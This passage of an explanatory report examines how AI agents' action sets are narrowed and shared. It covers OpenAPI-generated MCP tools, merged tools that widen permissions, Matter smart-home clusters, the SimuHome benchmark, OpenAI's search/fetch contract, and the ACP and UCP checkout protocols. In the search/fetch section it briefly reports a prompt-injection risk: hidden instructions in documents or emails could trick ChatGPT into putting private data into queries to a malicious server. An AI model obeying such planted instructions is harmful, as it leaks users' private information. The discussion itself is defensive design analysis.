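A generator can automate part of the selection by keeping only the read-only GET operations, because an OpenAPI document lists the method of each operation. This would remove about half of the 6,966 operations in the paired documents and prevent most accidental damage. But 3,418 operations would remain, and some of them may read things that an agent should never see.

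Mastouri and colleagues tried a subtler filter, which removes six categories that official developers tend to leave out: authentication, authorization, settings, user management, destructive operations and outdated operations. Combined with a simple kind of merging, it reduced the 8,890 generated tools to 6,768. GitHub would still have 789 tools. The median per service fell from 73 to 49, compared with 18 for the official servers that rely on REST.

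The filter also has gaps. It removes an operation only if all of the operation's labels fall into the six categories, so an operation labelled both "destructive" and "data / storage" stays. Deleting a database could well carry both labels. The operations for managing encryption and signing keys also stay, because official developers omitted only about 87% of them and the filter's threshold is slightly higher. How often developers omit an operation is a reasonable guide to whether most agents can do without it, but a poor guide to how much harm it could do, since a rarely omitted operation may still be dangerous.

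A better filter could close these gaps, but no OpenAPI document specifies what a particular agent is for. One shop may want an agent that can look up Stripe payments but not refund them, while another wants an agent that handles refunds. A program that used only Stripe's OpenAPI document would select the same tools for both shops.

For the same reason, each customer has to narrow a company's official selection further. Customers can do this on the server only if it lets them switch tools off, which 23 of the 87 servers (26.4%) did. Those servers tended to be larger, with a median of 35 tools against 16 for the rest. Customers of the other servers would have to filter the tools in the agent product or at a gateway.

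In December 2025 GitHub (2025) began letting users of its server enable single tools by name. Previously they could choose only among groups of tools, so someone who needed one tool for reading files and another for reading pull requests (proposed changes to code) had to load two groups with 27 tools in all. The server's read-only mode blocks any tool that writes, even one the user has requested by name, according to its June 2026 documentation (GitHub, 2026).

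The same documentation shows why such a list is necessary even when the agent's account has limited rights. GitHub's tokens carry scopes, which are broad permissions such as `repo` for work on repositories. The tool that reads the details of automated workflows and the tool that starts them both require the `repo` scope. A token that lets the agent read workflow details therefore also lets it start workflows, unless the list of tools leaves out the tool for starting them.

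### Several operations behind one name

Selection can also become coarser when a designer combines several operations into one tool. Of the 968 official tools that Mastouri and colleagues matched to an OpenAPI document, 869 correspond to a single operation. The other 99 combine several, and most of these follow one of five patterns. If an administrator grants permission tool by tool, a tool that follows any of these patterns can allow more than the administrator intended.

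| Pattern | Tools | Example | What a permission may now include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection/Item Merge | 33 | Shortcut: list all workflows or fetch one | Listing everything, when the agent needed one known item |
| Multi-View Read | 20 | Grafana: list, search or look up an organisation's users | The widest of the views, though still only reading |
| Lifecycle Action Bundle | 16 | GitGuardian: assign, resolve, ignore or reopen an incident | Dismissing an incident, when the agent only had to assign it |
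| Scope Unification | 12 | Mailgun: email statistics for one domain or the whole account | The whole account, when the agent needed one domain |
| CRUD Collapse | 6 | GitHub: read, change or delete a notification subscription | Changing and deleting, when the agent only had to read |

The first two patterns make up more than half of the merged tools, and they widen only what the agent can read. That is harmless for a list of workflows but would be serious for patient records, where an agent allowed to open only the file whose number it was given could instead list every patient. Scope Unification is also harmless in Mailgun's tool, which only returns statistics, but it would be serious in a tool that deleted messages from either one domain or the whole account.

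The Lifecycle Action Bundle widens what the agent can change. GitGuardian, for example, looks for passwords and keys that have leaked into code. A team might reasonably let an agent assign each leak to an engineer but want a person to decide which leaks to ignore. If a single `manage_incident` tool does both, the team cannot enforce that split by allowing or blocking tools. CRUD Collapse (create, read, update and delete) widens the agent's access most, since it can combine reading and deleting in one tool. Official developers used it rarely, and only for simple objects such as notification settings, where a mistake would do little harm.

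Once separate tools are merged into one, an administrator can no longer grant some and withhold others by name. The administrator can still restrict individual operations by checking the input that selects them, but the rule then has to cover the tool's inputs as well as its name. Merging does not enlarge the action space of an agent that would have received all the separate tools anyway.

Some of GitHub's recent tool mergers are harmless, and others are riskier. In October 2025, GitHub (2025) combined six tools for reading pull requests into one, `pull_request_read`, with a `method` input to select among them. Permission to use the combined tool is still permission to read. The labels group has a `label_write` tool that can create, update or delete a label, so an agent allowed to add labels can also delete them. Later that month, GitHub (2025) merged several tools for reviewing pull requests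 into `pull_request_review_write`. GitHub says that having fewer tools makes configurations leaner, the model's reasoning clearer and performance faster. Models do tend to choose less accurately from long lists, so services have a real reason to merge tools, and that reason is strongest for the large services where precise permissions would be most useful.

AutoMCP uses only the Collection/Item Merge. Mastouri and colleagues tested it on 232 operations, and all of them worked as before, whether the tool was asked for one item or the full list. The test confirms that the merged tools function correctly, but it does not address whether an agent with permission for one item should be able to list them all.

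Developers also sometimes build several tools on one operation. Mastouri and colleagues found 136 operations used by more than one tool, about two thirds of which read data. Many of these tools appear to offer narrower views of the same data for particular tasks. A generator that makes one tool per operation would not produce them.

### What is left for the designer

Generation saves the most work on **adapters**, one of the six kinds of work that go into a narrow interface. For a REST service with an accurate OpenAPI document, a program can write the code that sends requests, handles logins and returns replies. The 2025 version of the study examined 1,164 public projects containing MCP servers and found that the median project had 920 lines of code and one contributor. The researchers infer that most of this effort is repetitive scaffolding. They measured the amount of code and how often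 it changed, not what it did. Their inference is still plausible because a large share of official servers only pass calls through.

Generating tools saves work only for operations that the API description covers. Brave, Firecrawl and Exa each had official servers with a few tools that AutoMCP could not generate. Across the official servers, such tools included unpublished operations and actions that carry out several calls in one step. Some functions have no programming interface. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a collection of scientific tools, gives the example of ChIP-Atlas, a biology database whose website offers an analysis that other software cannot request.

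A generator does only part of the work of writing schemas. It copies the names, types and allowed values from the API description, but these are the values that the service accepts, and a designer often wants to allow fewer. GitHub's search accepts any text, and its other operations accept any repository that the account can reach. If an agent should work on only two repositories, somebody has to write those two into the schema or restrict the account. Descriptions written for programmers also need rewriting for models. The study's test calls specified the tool in advance, so somebody still has to test whether a model picks the right one.

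Generating tools from an API description changes the work of security review more than it reduces it. Because the generated functions all have the same form, reviewers can examine the generator once instead of reading every adapter. But they also have to review a much longer list of actions, unless someone has shortened it first.

A company can keep its adapters current with little work by rerunning the generator whenever its OpenAPI document changes, and *DeltaMCP* (2026) proposes a way to regenerate servers incrementally. But regeneration could also widen the interface without anyone deciding that it should. If Stripe adds an operation that changes where payouts go, the regenerated server will make it available to the agent. To prevent this, a designer has to list the permitted operations and have the generator leave out everything else, including operations added later.

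The remaining work is **choosing the actions**, which is what makes an interface narrow. Generation saves almost none of this work and does not make the choice reusable. AutoMCP could produce working servers for the office and family calendars, but their tools would differ as the services do, so a designer who has picked safe operations for the first calendar would have to read through the second one's whole list.

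## How does Matter let one set of device actions serve many products?

Matter, a smart-home standard, defines device actions the same way across brands, so a designer who has decided what an agent may do with one lamp can reuse that decision for another brand's lamp. The Connectivity Standards Alliance, an industry group, launched Matter in October 2022 with backing from Amazon, Apple, Google, Samsung and others. Samsung Research's *CSA Matter 1.6 Release* describes a programme made up of a specification, an open-source software kit for building devices, and certification.

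In Matter, a controller is software, such as a phone app or a smart-home hub, that sends commands to devices. An agent can act through a controller. Each maker writes the adapter once, inside its own device, and any controller that supports that kind of device can use the same commands.

### Inside a smart lock

*Matter Data Model and device types*, from the chip maker Nordic Semiconductor, uses a door lock to explain Matter's structure. The table follows that explanation from the whole device down to single actions.

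| Part | What it is | In the lock |
|---|---|---|
| Node | A device, or part of one, with its own network address | The lock |
| Endpoint | One function of the node | Endpoint 0 handles setup; endpoint 1 works the bolt |
| Device type | The official list of what an endpoint must contain | Door Lock, which requires the Identify and Door Lock clusters |
| Cluster | A named group of related attributes, commands and events | Door Lock |
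| Attribute | A value that a controller can read and sometimes change | `LockState`: locked, unlocked or moving |
| Command | A request to do something | `LockDoor`, `UnlockDoor` |
| Event | A record of something that happened | `DoorLockAlarm`, after a jam or too many wrong PIN codes |

A household can easily write a rule that lets an agent lock doors but never unlock them, because Matter defines locking and unlocking as separate commands. The rule permits only `LockDoor`. Permitting the whole Door Lock cluster would also give the agent `UnlockDoor` and `SetCredential`, which registers a PIN code or another way of opening the door.

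Two locks can share a device type even if one opens with a PIN code and the other with a fingerprint. Matter handles such differences with optional features. Each cluster on a device has a `FeatureMap` attribute, a number whose binary digits show which features the device has. In a simplified example from Nordic Semiconductor's *Matter clusters and their content*, the first digit stands for fingerprints, the second for radio tags and the third for PIN codes. A lock with the value 110 in binary, or 6 in decimal, accepts fingerprints and radio tags but not PIN codes. A controller can read this number from any lock, so its developers don't need to keep a list of models.

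Choosing a feature can add requirements. A lock with the door position feature must also report whether the door is open, and may report how long the door has been open.

A feature can also take commands away. The On/Off cluster gained a feature called `OffOnly` in its sixth revision, according to the machine-readable definition in Pigweed, a software library for small devices. A device with this feature accepts `Off` but not `On`, which would suit a hob that nobody should switch on from another room. The device itself enforces this narrow interface, whatever tools the agent has.

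### One command for two lamps

Suppose the household has a hall lamp from one maker and a kitchen lamp from another, and asks the agent to set both to half brightness. Only endpoint 0 has a fixed purpose, so the makers may have put the light on different endpoints. The controller therefore first reads each lamp's Descriptor cluster, which lists the lamp's device types and clusters. It then reads the `FeatureMap` of each lamp's Level Control cluster. Both have the value 3, or 11 in binary, which means that the cluster works with On/Off and follows the rules for lighting.

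The controller can now send the same command to both lamps. Two further inputs that control special cases are left out here.

| | Hall lamp | Kitchen lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | 1 | 2 |
| Cluster | Level Control (0x0008) | Level Control (0x0008) |
| Command | `MoveToLevel` | `MoveToLevel` |
| Level | 127 | 127 |
| Transition time | 0 | 0 |

The number 127 comes from Matter's brightness scale, which runs from 1 (dimmest) to 254 (brightest) under the lighting rules reproduced in the documentation of the open-source program matter.js. The household's `dim_light` tool uses percent, so its adapter multiplies 50 by 2.54. The rules forbid a level of 0, so for a request of 0% the adapter has to send `Off` from the On/Off cluster or return an error. The household needs only one such adapter for all its Matter lamps. In Apple's programming framework for app developers, the same command is called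 `moveToLevel`.

The specification also separates dimming a light from switching it on or off. `MoveToLevel` can lower a lamp to its dimmest setting but cannot switch it off, and it normally has no effect on a lamp that is already off. `MoveToLevelWithOnOff` can change the level and also switch the lamp on or off. A household that wants its agent only to dim lights can permit the first command and block the second.

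The shared meaning has limits even for a lamp, because Matter defines only the two ends of the brightness scale and leaves the steps between them to the maker. The hall and kitchen lamps may therefore not look equally bright at level 127. An agent that needs a certain amount of light would have to check a light sensor.

Other appliances reuse the same clusters. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a home using Matter's clusters. Of its 17 device types, 11 have On/Off, including the dishwasher, humidifier and television, and five have Fan Control. The television also has Level Control, presumably for its volume, and clusters for channels, playback and remote-control keys. A developer who has written code for switching and dimming lamps therefore already has part of the code a television needs.

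This reuse also means that a careless permission allows more than it appears to. An agent with permission to use Level Control on any device could dim the lamps and also turn the television up to full volume. To prevent this, the household's rule has to name the device or device type as well as the command.

### What makes the meaning binding

Under MCP, two calendar servers can give `delete_event` different effects. Matter prevents such differences with two sets of documents and a test. The Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter Application Cluster Specification* (2023) defines clusters, which are general interfaces for use in many kinds of product, and specifies how each one behaves. The Alliance's *Matter Device Library Specification* (2025) sets the requirements for each device type. For example, a product must include the Level Control cluster to be called a Dimmable Light under Matter.

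Within a cluster, every attribute, command and event is mandatory, optional or dependent on a feature. An attribute has a data type and may have limits on its values, and a command has a required level of access. The device maker can choose which optional parts to include, but whatever it includes must work as the specification describes.

Makers who want certification must show that their products meet these requirements. The Alliance does not certify functions that a maker has invented, although the maker may still ship them. According to Nordic Semiconductor, a maker that wants a new cluster to become certifiable must submit a specification, get it approved and persuade at least two other companies to support it. This rule slows additions, but it also prevents one company from setting standard actions alone.

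Matter's tests can go further than MCP's because Matter's specification defines what should happen to the device. If a lamp acknowledges `Off` but stays lit, it violates the cluster's requirements.

### What Matter covers

The Alliance released Matter 1.6 on 17 June 2026, according to MacRumors' *Matter 1.6 Announced With NFC Setup, Cross-Ecosystem Device Sharing, and Smarter Thermostats* (2026). Version 1.6.1 was out by early November. Schock reports in *Matter Server 9.3* (2026) that this version adds no device types but lets a controller address a whole group of devices, such as all the lamps in a room, with one message.

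Matter 1.6 adds no device categories either, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*. The last release to add any was Matter 1.5 in November 2025. The Alliance's *Matter 1.5 Introduces Cameras, Closures, and Enhanced Energy Management Capabilities* describes that release as a major expansion. The closures it introduced are things that seal an opening, such as garage doors, gates and roof windows.

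Nordic Semiconductor lists more than 70 Matter device types, counting both controllers, such as wall switches, and the devices they operate. The types include lamps, locks, thermostats, ovens, robot vacuum cleaners, car chargers and solar panels.

Matter 1.6 also adds a safer action to its vocabulary. A controller used to change a thermostat's temperature or mode by sending a direct command, but it can now send a suggestion instead. The suggestion has a time limit and refers to one of the thermostat's presets. The thermostat compares it with the user's preferences and recent changes, and returns a standard explanation if it does not follow the suggestion. An agent limited to suggestions would leave the final decision to rules the user has set in the thermostat.

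### A few general tools and a closed list

Seo and colleagues built SimuHome to test how well language models control a home. The simulator updates temperature, humidity, light and air quality every tenth of a second, so an air conditioner cools a room gradually. It can also run faster than real time to show whether a scheduled action worked.

Agents in SimuHome have 17 tools, most of which only read information, such as the devices in a room or the documentation for a cluster. The main tool for changing something is `execute_command`, which takes a device, an endpoint, a cluster, a command and the command's inputs, so there is no separate tool for every action.

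`execute_command` can run only commands that the clusters define. The simulator has 29 clusters and fewer than 40 commands, not counting replies, so a person can read the full list in a few minutes. If the model writes any other command, the simulator returns an error.

A reviewer would also have to check `write_attribute`, another SimuHome tool, which sets a device's attributes directly. Its schema accepts any value, but the tool can only set attributes that the device has, so its effects are still limited. Scheduling tools let an agent run the same actions later or cancel them. The interface is therefore narrow even though its main tools look general.

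It is still broader than many households would want, since it includes everything the simulated devices can do. The program that runs the tools could narrow it further with a rule that checks each cluster and command against a list of permitted ones. The rule has to examine the inputs, as it would for GitHub's merged tools, but the same rule works for every brand because the inputs come from a shared vocabulary.

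### What SimuHome found

The benchmark has 600 episodes, each a request in a particular home. They cover six kinds of task, and half the requests of each kind are impossible, such as a request for a humidifier the home doesn't have. The agent has to notice the problem and explain it. The researchers tested 18 models. The table shows success rates for GPT-4.1, which they call the best model without extended reasoning, and GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before acting.

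| Task | GPT-4.1, possible | GPT-4.1, impossible | GPT-5.1, possible | GPT-5.1, impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report a reading or setting | 98% | 82% | 100% | 94% |
| Act on a hint, such as "It feels sticky" | 44% | 44% | 80% | 50% |
| Carry out an explicit instruction | 84% | 88% | 86% | 92% |
| Schedule an action for a set time | 50% | 12% | 60% | 100% |
| Schedule an action around one device's finish | 46% | 34% | 72% | 92% |
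| Coordinate two or more running devices | 34% | 32% | 56% | 44% |

Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so most of them could be off by ten points or more by chance alone. The gap between direct control and scheduling is too large to be due to chance, at least for GPT-4.1.

Seo and colleagues describe direct control as reliable, which is fair compared with scheduling. But even Llama 4 Maverick, which scored highest on instructions that could be carried out, failed six of 50 (a score of 88%). Some of these failures may have been harmless, because an agent also fails if it reaches the right result without first checking which devices are in the room. SimuHome does not include door locks, for which a failure would matter more than for a lamp.

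A closed command list helps agents partly because it makes mistakes easy to detect. In over 40% of the successful episodes with explicit instructions, the agent first made an invalid call, read the error message and corrected itself, so it did not need to know Matter's commands perfectly in advance. But the list could not make up for a very weak model. The smallest Llama model in the study scored zero on every task with the same commands.

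The error message only helps when a command is invalid. In 71% of the cases where GPT-4.1 failed to act correctly on a hint, it chose the wrong device, chose the wrong command or skipped a step, such as switching on an appliance before adjusting it. In one impossible request, the user wanted the kitchen warmer, but the kitchen had no heat pump. GPT-4.1 turned up the one in the living room instead, using only valid commands. Only a rule about which rooms the agent may heat, or a better model, would have prevented this.

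To schedule devices, an agent has to do reasoning that no command list can supply. Suppose the washing machine has 60 minutes left, the dishwasher needs 45, and the user wants both to finish together. Matter's Operational State cluster gives the agent the remaining time and a `Start` command. The agent still has to work out that the dishwasher should start in 15 minutes and write a schedule that turns it on and then starts it. Even GPT-5.1 succeeded at only 56% of such coordinated tasks.

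Some of the failures come from the design of the scheduling tool, which is part of SimuHome and not a Matter command. The tool confirms that it has stored a schedule but does not check whether the commands will work or report if they later fail. When the researchers told GPT-4.1 immediately that its scheduled commands had failed, it recovered in 55% to 67% of cases. When they only asked it to review its own schedule, it recovered from at most 18.5% of the failures in scheduling around when one device finishes, and from none of the failures in coordinated scheduling.

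The researchers conclude that the models are the main bottleneck. They regard the recovery rates as an upper limit, because a real home may not detect every failure immediately. But many homes could report a rejected command, and the result suggests that clearer feedback would help a lot. GPT-5.1 dates from November 2025, so newer models may well schedule better.

Speed is another obstacle. GPT-4.1 took an average of 23 seconds to carry out an explicit, feasible instruction and GPT-5.1 took 79, which is a long time to wait for a light to turn on.

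SimuHome does not measure how much the shared vocabulary itself helps. That would require testing the same models in the same home with a different set of tools for each brand. The simulated devices also follow the cluster definitions exactly, which real products from dozens of makers may not.

In *OmniSmartHome*, published in September, a second research team (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) ran its episodes on the same simulator and took its types of request from it. The team added images and directional sound, so a user can point at a lamp or say "Silence that humming noise". People acted out 272 of the 1,632 episodes in real rooms. The 16 models tested did well when the user named the device but much worse when they had to work out which one the user meant.

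The team could study this new problem without designing another set of devices and commands, which is the kind of repeated work a shared vocabulary is meant to avoid. This is modest evidence for Matter, though, because the researchers reused one piece of software. It would be stronger evidence if the same agent worked without changes in two independent simulators.

### Between the standard and the home

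An agent can use a command in the specification only if both the device and the controller support it. The Alliance expects the time from specification to product to vary by company and product type.

Energy readings took more than two years to reach Apple's Home app. MacRumors' *Matter 1.3 Specification Adds Energy Reporting, Electric Vehicle Charging, Water Management Support* (2024) reported that the Alliance added them to the standard in May 2024. Apple's app can show them only from iOS 27, according to *Matter 1.6 verbindet Apple Home, Alexa und Google enger*. T3's *Google Home’s new updates include smoother Gemini responses, Nest Cam improvements* reports that Google has added them to its Home app on Android. Until a platform adds such a feature, people usually have to open the maker's own app, and an agent needs a separate adapter for the maker's service.

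Cameras have moved only slightly faster. They entered the standard on 20 November 2025, the date of CE Pro's *Connectivity Standards Alliance Releases Matter 1.5, Adding Cameras, Closures and New Energy* (2025). Eight months later, the hub maker Homey became one of the few platforms certified for Matter 1.5, according to Wilmot (2026) in *Homey just became one of the few smart home platforms certified for Matter 1.5*. Google's Nest cameras appeared in the Alliance's database of certified products in August 2026, according to Ben (2026) in *Matter für Nest-Kameras*. Schock reports that Home Assistant users needed the November 2026 release to use Matter cameras.

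A platform that supports a newer version of Matter may not support everything in the older ones. In June 2026 MacRumors noted that Apple's Home app still lacked some features of Matter 1.4, which came out in November 2024. An agent could therefore be able to use only some of a certified device's functions, even on a platform that supports Matter.

Some functions of a certified device may still work only through one company's service. Expansión's *Apple hará tu casa más inteligente* (2026) describes new Matter-certified cameras from LG and Apple that can recognise familiar faces, pets and packages. The cameras store their recordings in the user's iCloud+ plan, Apple's paid storage. An agent on another platform could probably show the live picture, but it might need access to Apple's service to find the recording of yesterday's delivery.

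### An unusually regular domain

These gaps appear in a field that is easier to standardise than most. A lamp is on or off, and its brightness is a single number. People already agree on what both mean, and a sensor can check the result. Most actions affect one room and can be undone in seconds. Lamp makers also have a reason to cooperate, because a lamp that works with every phone and hub is easier to sell.

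Cameras have less of this regularity, which may explain why they joined Matter three years after its launch. Makers can agree on how to send video more easily than on how long to keep recordings, whom to recognise or what to charge. Office software has even less regularity. Before the office calendar and the family calendar could share even `delete_event`, their makers would have to agree on what happens to the rest of a weekly series when one event is deleted.

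## Where else have agents been given a common list of actions?

Document collections and online shops vary far more than lamps do, but companies have written short lists of common actions for both. OpenAI defined two actions for looking things up in any collection of documents. Two rival groups defined nearly the same five steps for online shopping. All these lists build on general formats such as MCP and OpenAPI.

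### Search and fetch

ChatGPT can draw on a company's own documents through an MCP server. Two features depend on this: deep research, which reads many sources and writes a cited report, and company knowledge, which answers questions from a workplace's connected files. According to OpenAI's *Building MCP servers for plugins and API integrations*, a server should offer two read-only tools with fixed names, inputs and results to work with these features.

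| Tool | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|
| `search` | A query, as one string | A list of items, each with an `id`, a `title` and a `url` |
| `fetch` | The `id` of one item, as a string | The item's `id`, `title`, full `text` and `url`, with optional `metadata` |

If a user asks about the quarterly plan, ChatGPT sends the question to `search` and gets a list of matching documents. It passes the `id` of a promising one to `fetch`, reads the full text and cites the document by its `url`. If the server leaves out the `url`, ChatGPT can still use the text but doesn't cite it.

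A programmer can write these steps once and use them with a server for legal contracts or one for laboratory notes. The shared interface also simplifies approval. OpenAI's sample request permits only `search` and `fetch` and lets both run without asking the user, but OpenAI advises developers to keep approval on for tools that can change data.

The contract does not limit how many results `search` returns or how long a document may be. It also can't guarantee that a tool called `search` only searches. An agent with only these two tools can still leak data. OpenAI warns that a malicious server can record the queries it receives, and that hidden instructions in a document or email could trick ChatGPT into putting private information into a query.

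OpenAI originally required both tools on any custom server that connected to ChatGPT, but it has since relaxed the requirement. FastMCP, a software library for building MCP servers, still carries a warning that ChatGPT rejects any server without both tools unless developer mode is on. One developer in *How to set up a remote MCP server*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, reported that a mock version of each tool was enough. A server for booking meeting rooms could apparently connect by adding two tools that did nothing useful.

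Developer mode removed the requirement for people who switched it on. InfoQ's *OpenAI Adds Full MCP Support to ChatGPT Developer Mode* (2025) reported that custom servers could now offer actions that write as well as read. OpenAI calls the mode "powerful but dangerous" in *ChatGPT Developer mode*. ChatGPT asks for confirmation before a write action by default, and treats any tool without MCP's read-only hint as one that writes. These safeguards give less assurance than a fixed pair of reading tools, because OpenAI warns that a tool marked read-only may still write.

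OpenAI now packages these connections as plugins, reusing the name of the feature it shut down in 2024. OpenAI's *Build an MCP server* recommends one tool for each distinct action, such as `list_projects` and `update_project`. It calls for `search` and `fetch` only if the plugin is to serve company knowledge, a feature that can also use the server's other read-only tools. Servers once needed both tools to connect, but now need them only for particular features.

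The same guide defines another common action, a read-only tool that returns the profile of the connected account so that ChatGPT can tell a user's work and personal accounts apart. Authors mark this tool with the label `openai/profile`, so it presumably does not need a particular name. The tool is optional, and users can connect several accounts without it.

### Five steps to a purchase

On 29 September 2025 OpenAI launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also published the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), developed with the payments company Stripe. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* now lists Meta as a third creator. Google followed on 11 January 2026 with the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), developed with Shopify, Etsy, Wayfair, Target and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Google Debuts ‘Universal’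 Protocol for Agentic Commerce* (2026).

Both protocols divide a checkout into the same steps. The ACP column below follows the documentation of Adyen, a payments company that supports ACP. The other column follows Universal Commerce Protocol.

| Step | ACP | UCP |
|---|---|---|
| Start a checkout | `POST /checkout_sessions` | `POST /checkout-sessions` |
| Read its current state | `GET /checkout_sessions/{id}` | `GET /checkout-sessions/{id}` |
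| Change items, address or delivery | `POST /checkout_sessions/{id}` | `PUT /checkout-sessions/{id}` |
| Place the order | `POST /checkout_sessions/{id}/complete` | `POST /checkout-sessions/{id}/complete` |
| Cancel | `POST /checkout_sessions/{id}/cancel` | `POST /checkout-sessions/{id}/cancel` |

The visible differences are that one protocol uses an underscore where the other uses a hyphen, and that they use different methods for making changes. A person would barely notice these differences, but a program written for one protocol would fail with the other. Payment details and the exact contents of each message also differ. Adyen requires merchants using ACP to support starting, changing and completing a checkout, but makes reading and cancelling optional.

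*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) describes Google's demonstration with a flower shop. The agent sends the shop an order for a bouquet and receives an identifier for the checkout. The shop lists the price as 3500, which means 35 dollars because UCP counts in cents. When the agent applies the discount code `10OFF`, the shop returns a discount of 350 and a new total of 3150. In ACP too, according to OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the shop sends back the full state of the cart after every change, so the agent never has to calculate a total itself.

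Because the steps are separate, someone who wants an agent to prepare purchases but never pay for them can permit the first three steps and block the fourth. This rule works at every shop that uses the protocol, much as a rule permitting only `LockDoor` works for every Matter lock. Over MCP, UCP's steps become tools such as `create_checkout` and `complete_checkout`, so a gateway can block `complete_checkout` by name.

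Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) has some protections of its own. It requires a unique key with every request to complete or cancel a checkout, so that an agent can repeat the request after a lost connection without ordering twice. Under its *Checkout Capability*, a shop can also require the buyer to authorise an order personally, for example because it is expensive or is the buyer's first.

### How a shop declares what it supports

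A shop that supports UCP publishes a file at a fixed address on its website, `/.well-known/ucp`. The file lists the shop's capabilities, such as checkout, along with the versions and payment methods it supports. The agent product has a similar file and sends that file's address with each request. The shop then follows the procedure in Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) to compare the two lists and keep only what they have in common.

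Suppose a shop supports the January and April 2026 versions of checkout, along with delivery options and discounts. The agent supports the April version of checkout and the same delivery options, but no discounts. They would use the April checkout with delivery. If the agent supported only a later version of checkout, they could use neither checkout nor delivery options, since delivery options extend checkout. With nothing left in common, the shop would report that the two are incompatible and could offer a link to its ordinary website.

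UCP also prevents two servers from defining the same tool name differently, which MCP does not. The name of the standard checkout, `dev.ucp.shopping.checkout`, contains the web address ucp.dev in reverse, and agent products must check that the definition comes from that site. A shop with its own version of checkout has to publish it under its own web address. Rijo points out that the check identifies who is making a claim but doesn't show that the claim deserves trust. A shop could still point to the correct definition and run software that doesn't follow it.

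Anyone could build software for ACP, but OpenAI reserved Instant Checkout for approved partners and asked merchants to apply. OpenAI's *Agentic Commerce* lists tests that a merchant must complete before going live, such as changing the delivery option and confirming that the shop recalculates the total. The merchant must also keep logs of the requests and replies. These tests check what the shop's software does, which a file listing its capabilities cannot show.

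Publishing a UCP file does not guarantee customers either. Anybody may use the vocabulary, but Google decides which shops its own products will buy from. Rijo (2026) reports in *Canada and Australia face 2027 wait for Google's Merchant Center UCP hub* that Google must select a US merchant before that merchant can choose its UCP features in Google's hub, and that Canadian and Australian merchants have to wait until 2027.

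### The price of having two

Google's engineers justified UCP with the familiar argument that a shared standard reduces the number of separate connections. Fifty places where people shop through an agent and fifty retailers could need 2,500 connections. One standard reduces that to 100 implementations. Two standards that everybody supports require 200, which still preserves more than nine tenths of the saving.

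The saving is less secure when there are few participants. With fifty agent products and fifty shops, it would take 25 rival vocabularies to eliminate the saving. With five of each, three vocabularies would require 30 implementations, compared with 25 for separate connections.

Most shops don't have to implement either protocol themselves. Shopify covers both ACP and UCP, and merchants on BigCommerce, Wix and Squarespace can switch on ACP through a service from Stripe, according to Search Engine Journal's *Agentic Commerce For Small Merchants*. Suppose the fifty retailers use five such platforms, each supporting both protocols, while each agent product supports only one. That would take 60 implementations, fewer than if there were a single standard and every retailer built its own implementation.

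Intermediaries then do the duplicated work. Adyen runs separate services for ACP and UCP, and its UCP integration has a sixth phase in which the agent product exchanges the shopper's payment details for a single-use token. Companies like Adyen can spread the cost of this work over many merchants.

Rules for agents are harder to pass on to an intermediary. A company that forbids its agents to place orders has to block the step that completes an order in both protocols, and review both lists when either changes. This is a small job with five matching steps, but it grows as actions are added, and UCP already covers searching catalogues, filling carts, tracking orders and linking accounts as well as checkout.

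The rival protocols may yet merge. In April 2026 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Salesforce and Stripe joined the council that steers UCP. Universal Commerce Protocol (2026) announced that the industry was "converging on UCP as the single open standard". This claim comes from one of the competitors, but it has some weight because Stripe and Meta also helped to create ACP. They could equally have joined to have a say in whichever protocol wins. OpenAI is not among the council's ten members. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026), published in October, advises merchants not to wait for one winner because there probably won't be one.

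### Alexa+ borrows the list

Amazon reused parts of UCP for Alexa+, its AI assistant, instead of writing a third vocabulary. Its instructions to merchants use UCP's path for starting a checkout and UCP's format for declaring payment methods. Alexa+ sends the shop the items and some details about the buyer. If the shop replies that the checkout is incomplete, Alexa+ gets the missing detail and sends an update.

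A shop that already supports UCP for Google should therefore have most of what Alexa+ needs. Some Amazon-specific work remains because Amazon lists the headers that Alexa+ sends and the status codes it expects. If a card is declined, for example, the shop must return a successful response with a message explaining the problem, because the software worked even though the payment failed.

This is stronger evidence of reuse than a long list of supporters, because Amazon competes with Google for shoppers. Rijo calls Amazon's arrival on the UCP council a surprise, coming eight months after it blocked web crawlers from Google, OpenAI and others. Amazon's instructions show that a rival found the vocabulary good enough to adopt, but not how many shops have connected to both assistants.

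### On paper and in use

Instant Checkout lasted about five months. When it launched, OpenAI said more than a million Shopify merchants would join soon. Forkast reports that the feature was gone by 4 March 2026. According to TechRound, Shopify's president, Harley Finkelstein, said only about a dozen Shopify merchants were using AI tools. OpenAI said the first version had not been flexible enough and that merchants would use their own checkouts.

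In May 2026 OpenAI's outdated specification page still described Instant Checkout as available to approved partners. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* describes checkout moving into merchants' own apps within ChatGPT or back to their websites. Those apps can technically take payments, but Forrester found in a later analysis that most merchants with apps appear to send customers to their own sites to pay. ACP remains a published standard with supporting software, but Instant Checkout, which was meant to bring it customers, is gone.

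Adoption of UCP is hard to judge. Rijo's explainer from September 2026 gives a figure of 26 sites. That figure presumably counts something stricter than published UCP files, because Shopify places one on its merchants' storefronts and has far more than 26 merchants. But a file that a platform publishes for a merchant shows only that an agent could buy there. Completed purchases would be a much better measure, and neither OpenAI nor Google appears to have published a count.

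Figures are also missing for how many servers have `search` and `fetch`. OpenAI's guides explain how to build the two tools but don't give a count, and any count would need care because it could include the mock versions.

### When a common list forms

A common vocabulary seems to need many providers that do nearly the same thing. Shops clearly meet this condition, and two groups of companies settled on the same five steps, although Google's group published second and could have learned from the first. `search` and `fetch` suit almost any collection of documents but are little use for booking a room. One developer in *How to set up a remote MCP server* complained that requiring them "breaks the whole point of building a mcp server". The complaint is fair for servers that take actions, but much weaker for the document servers the contract was designed for.

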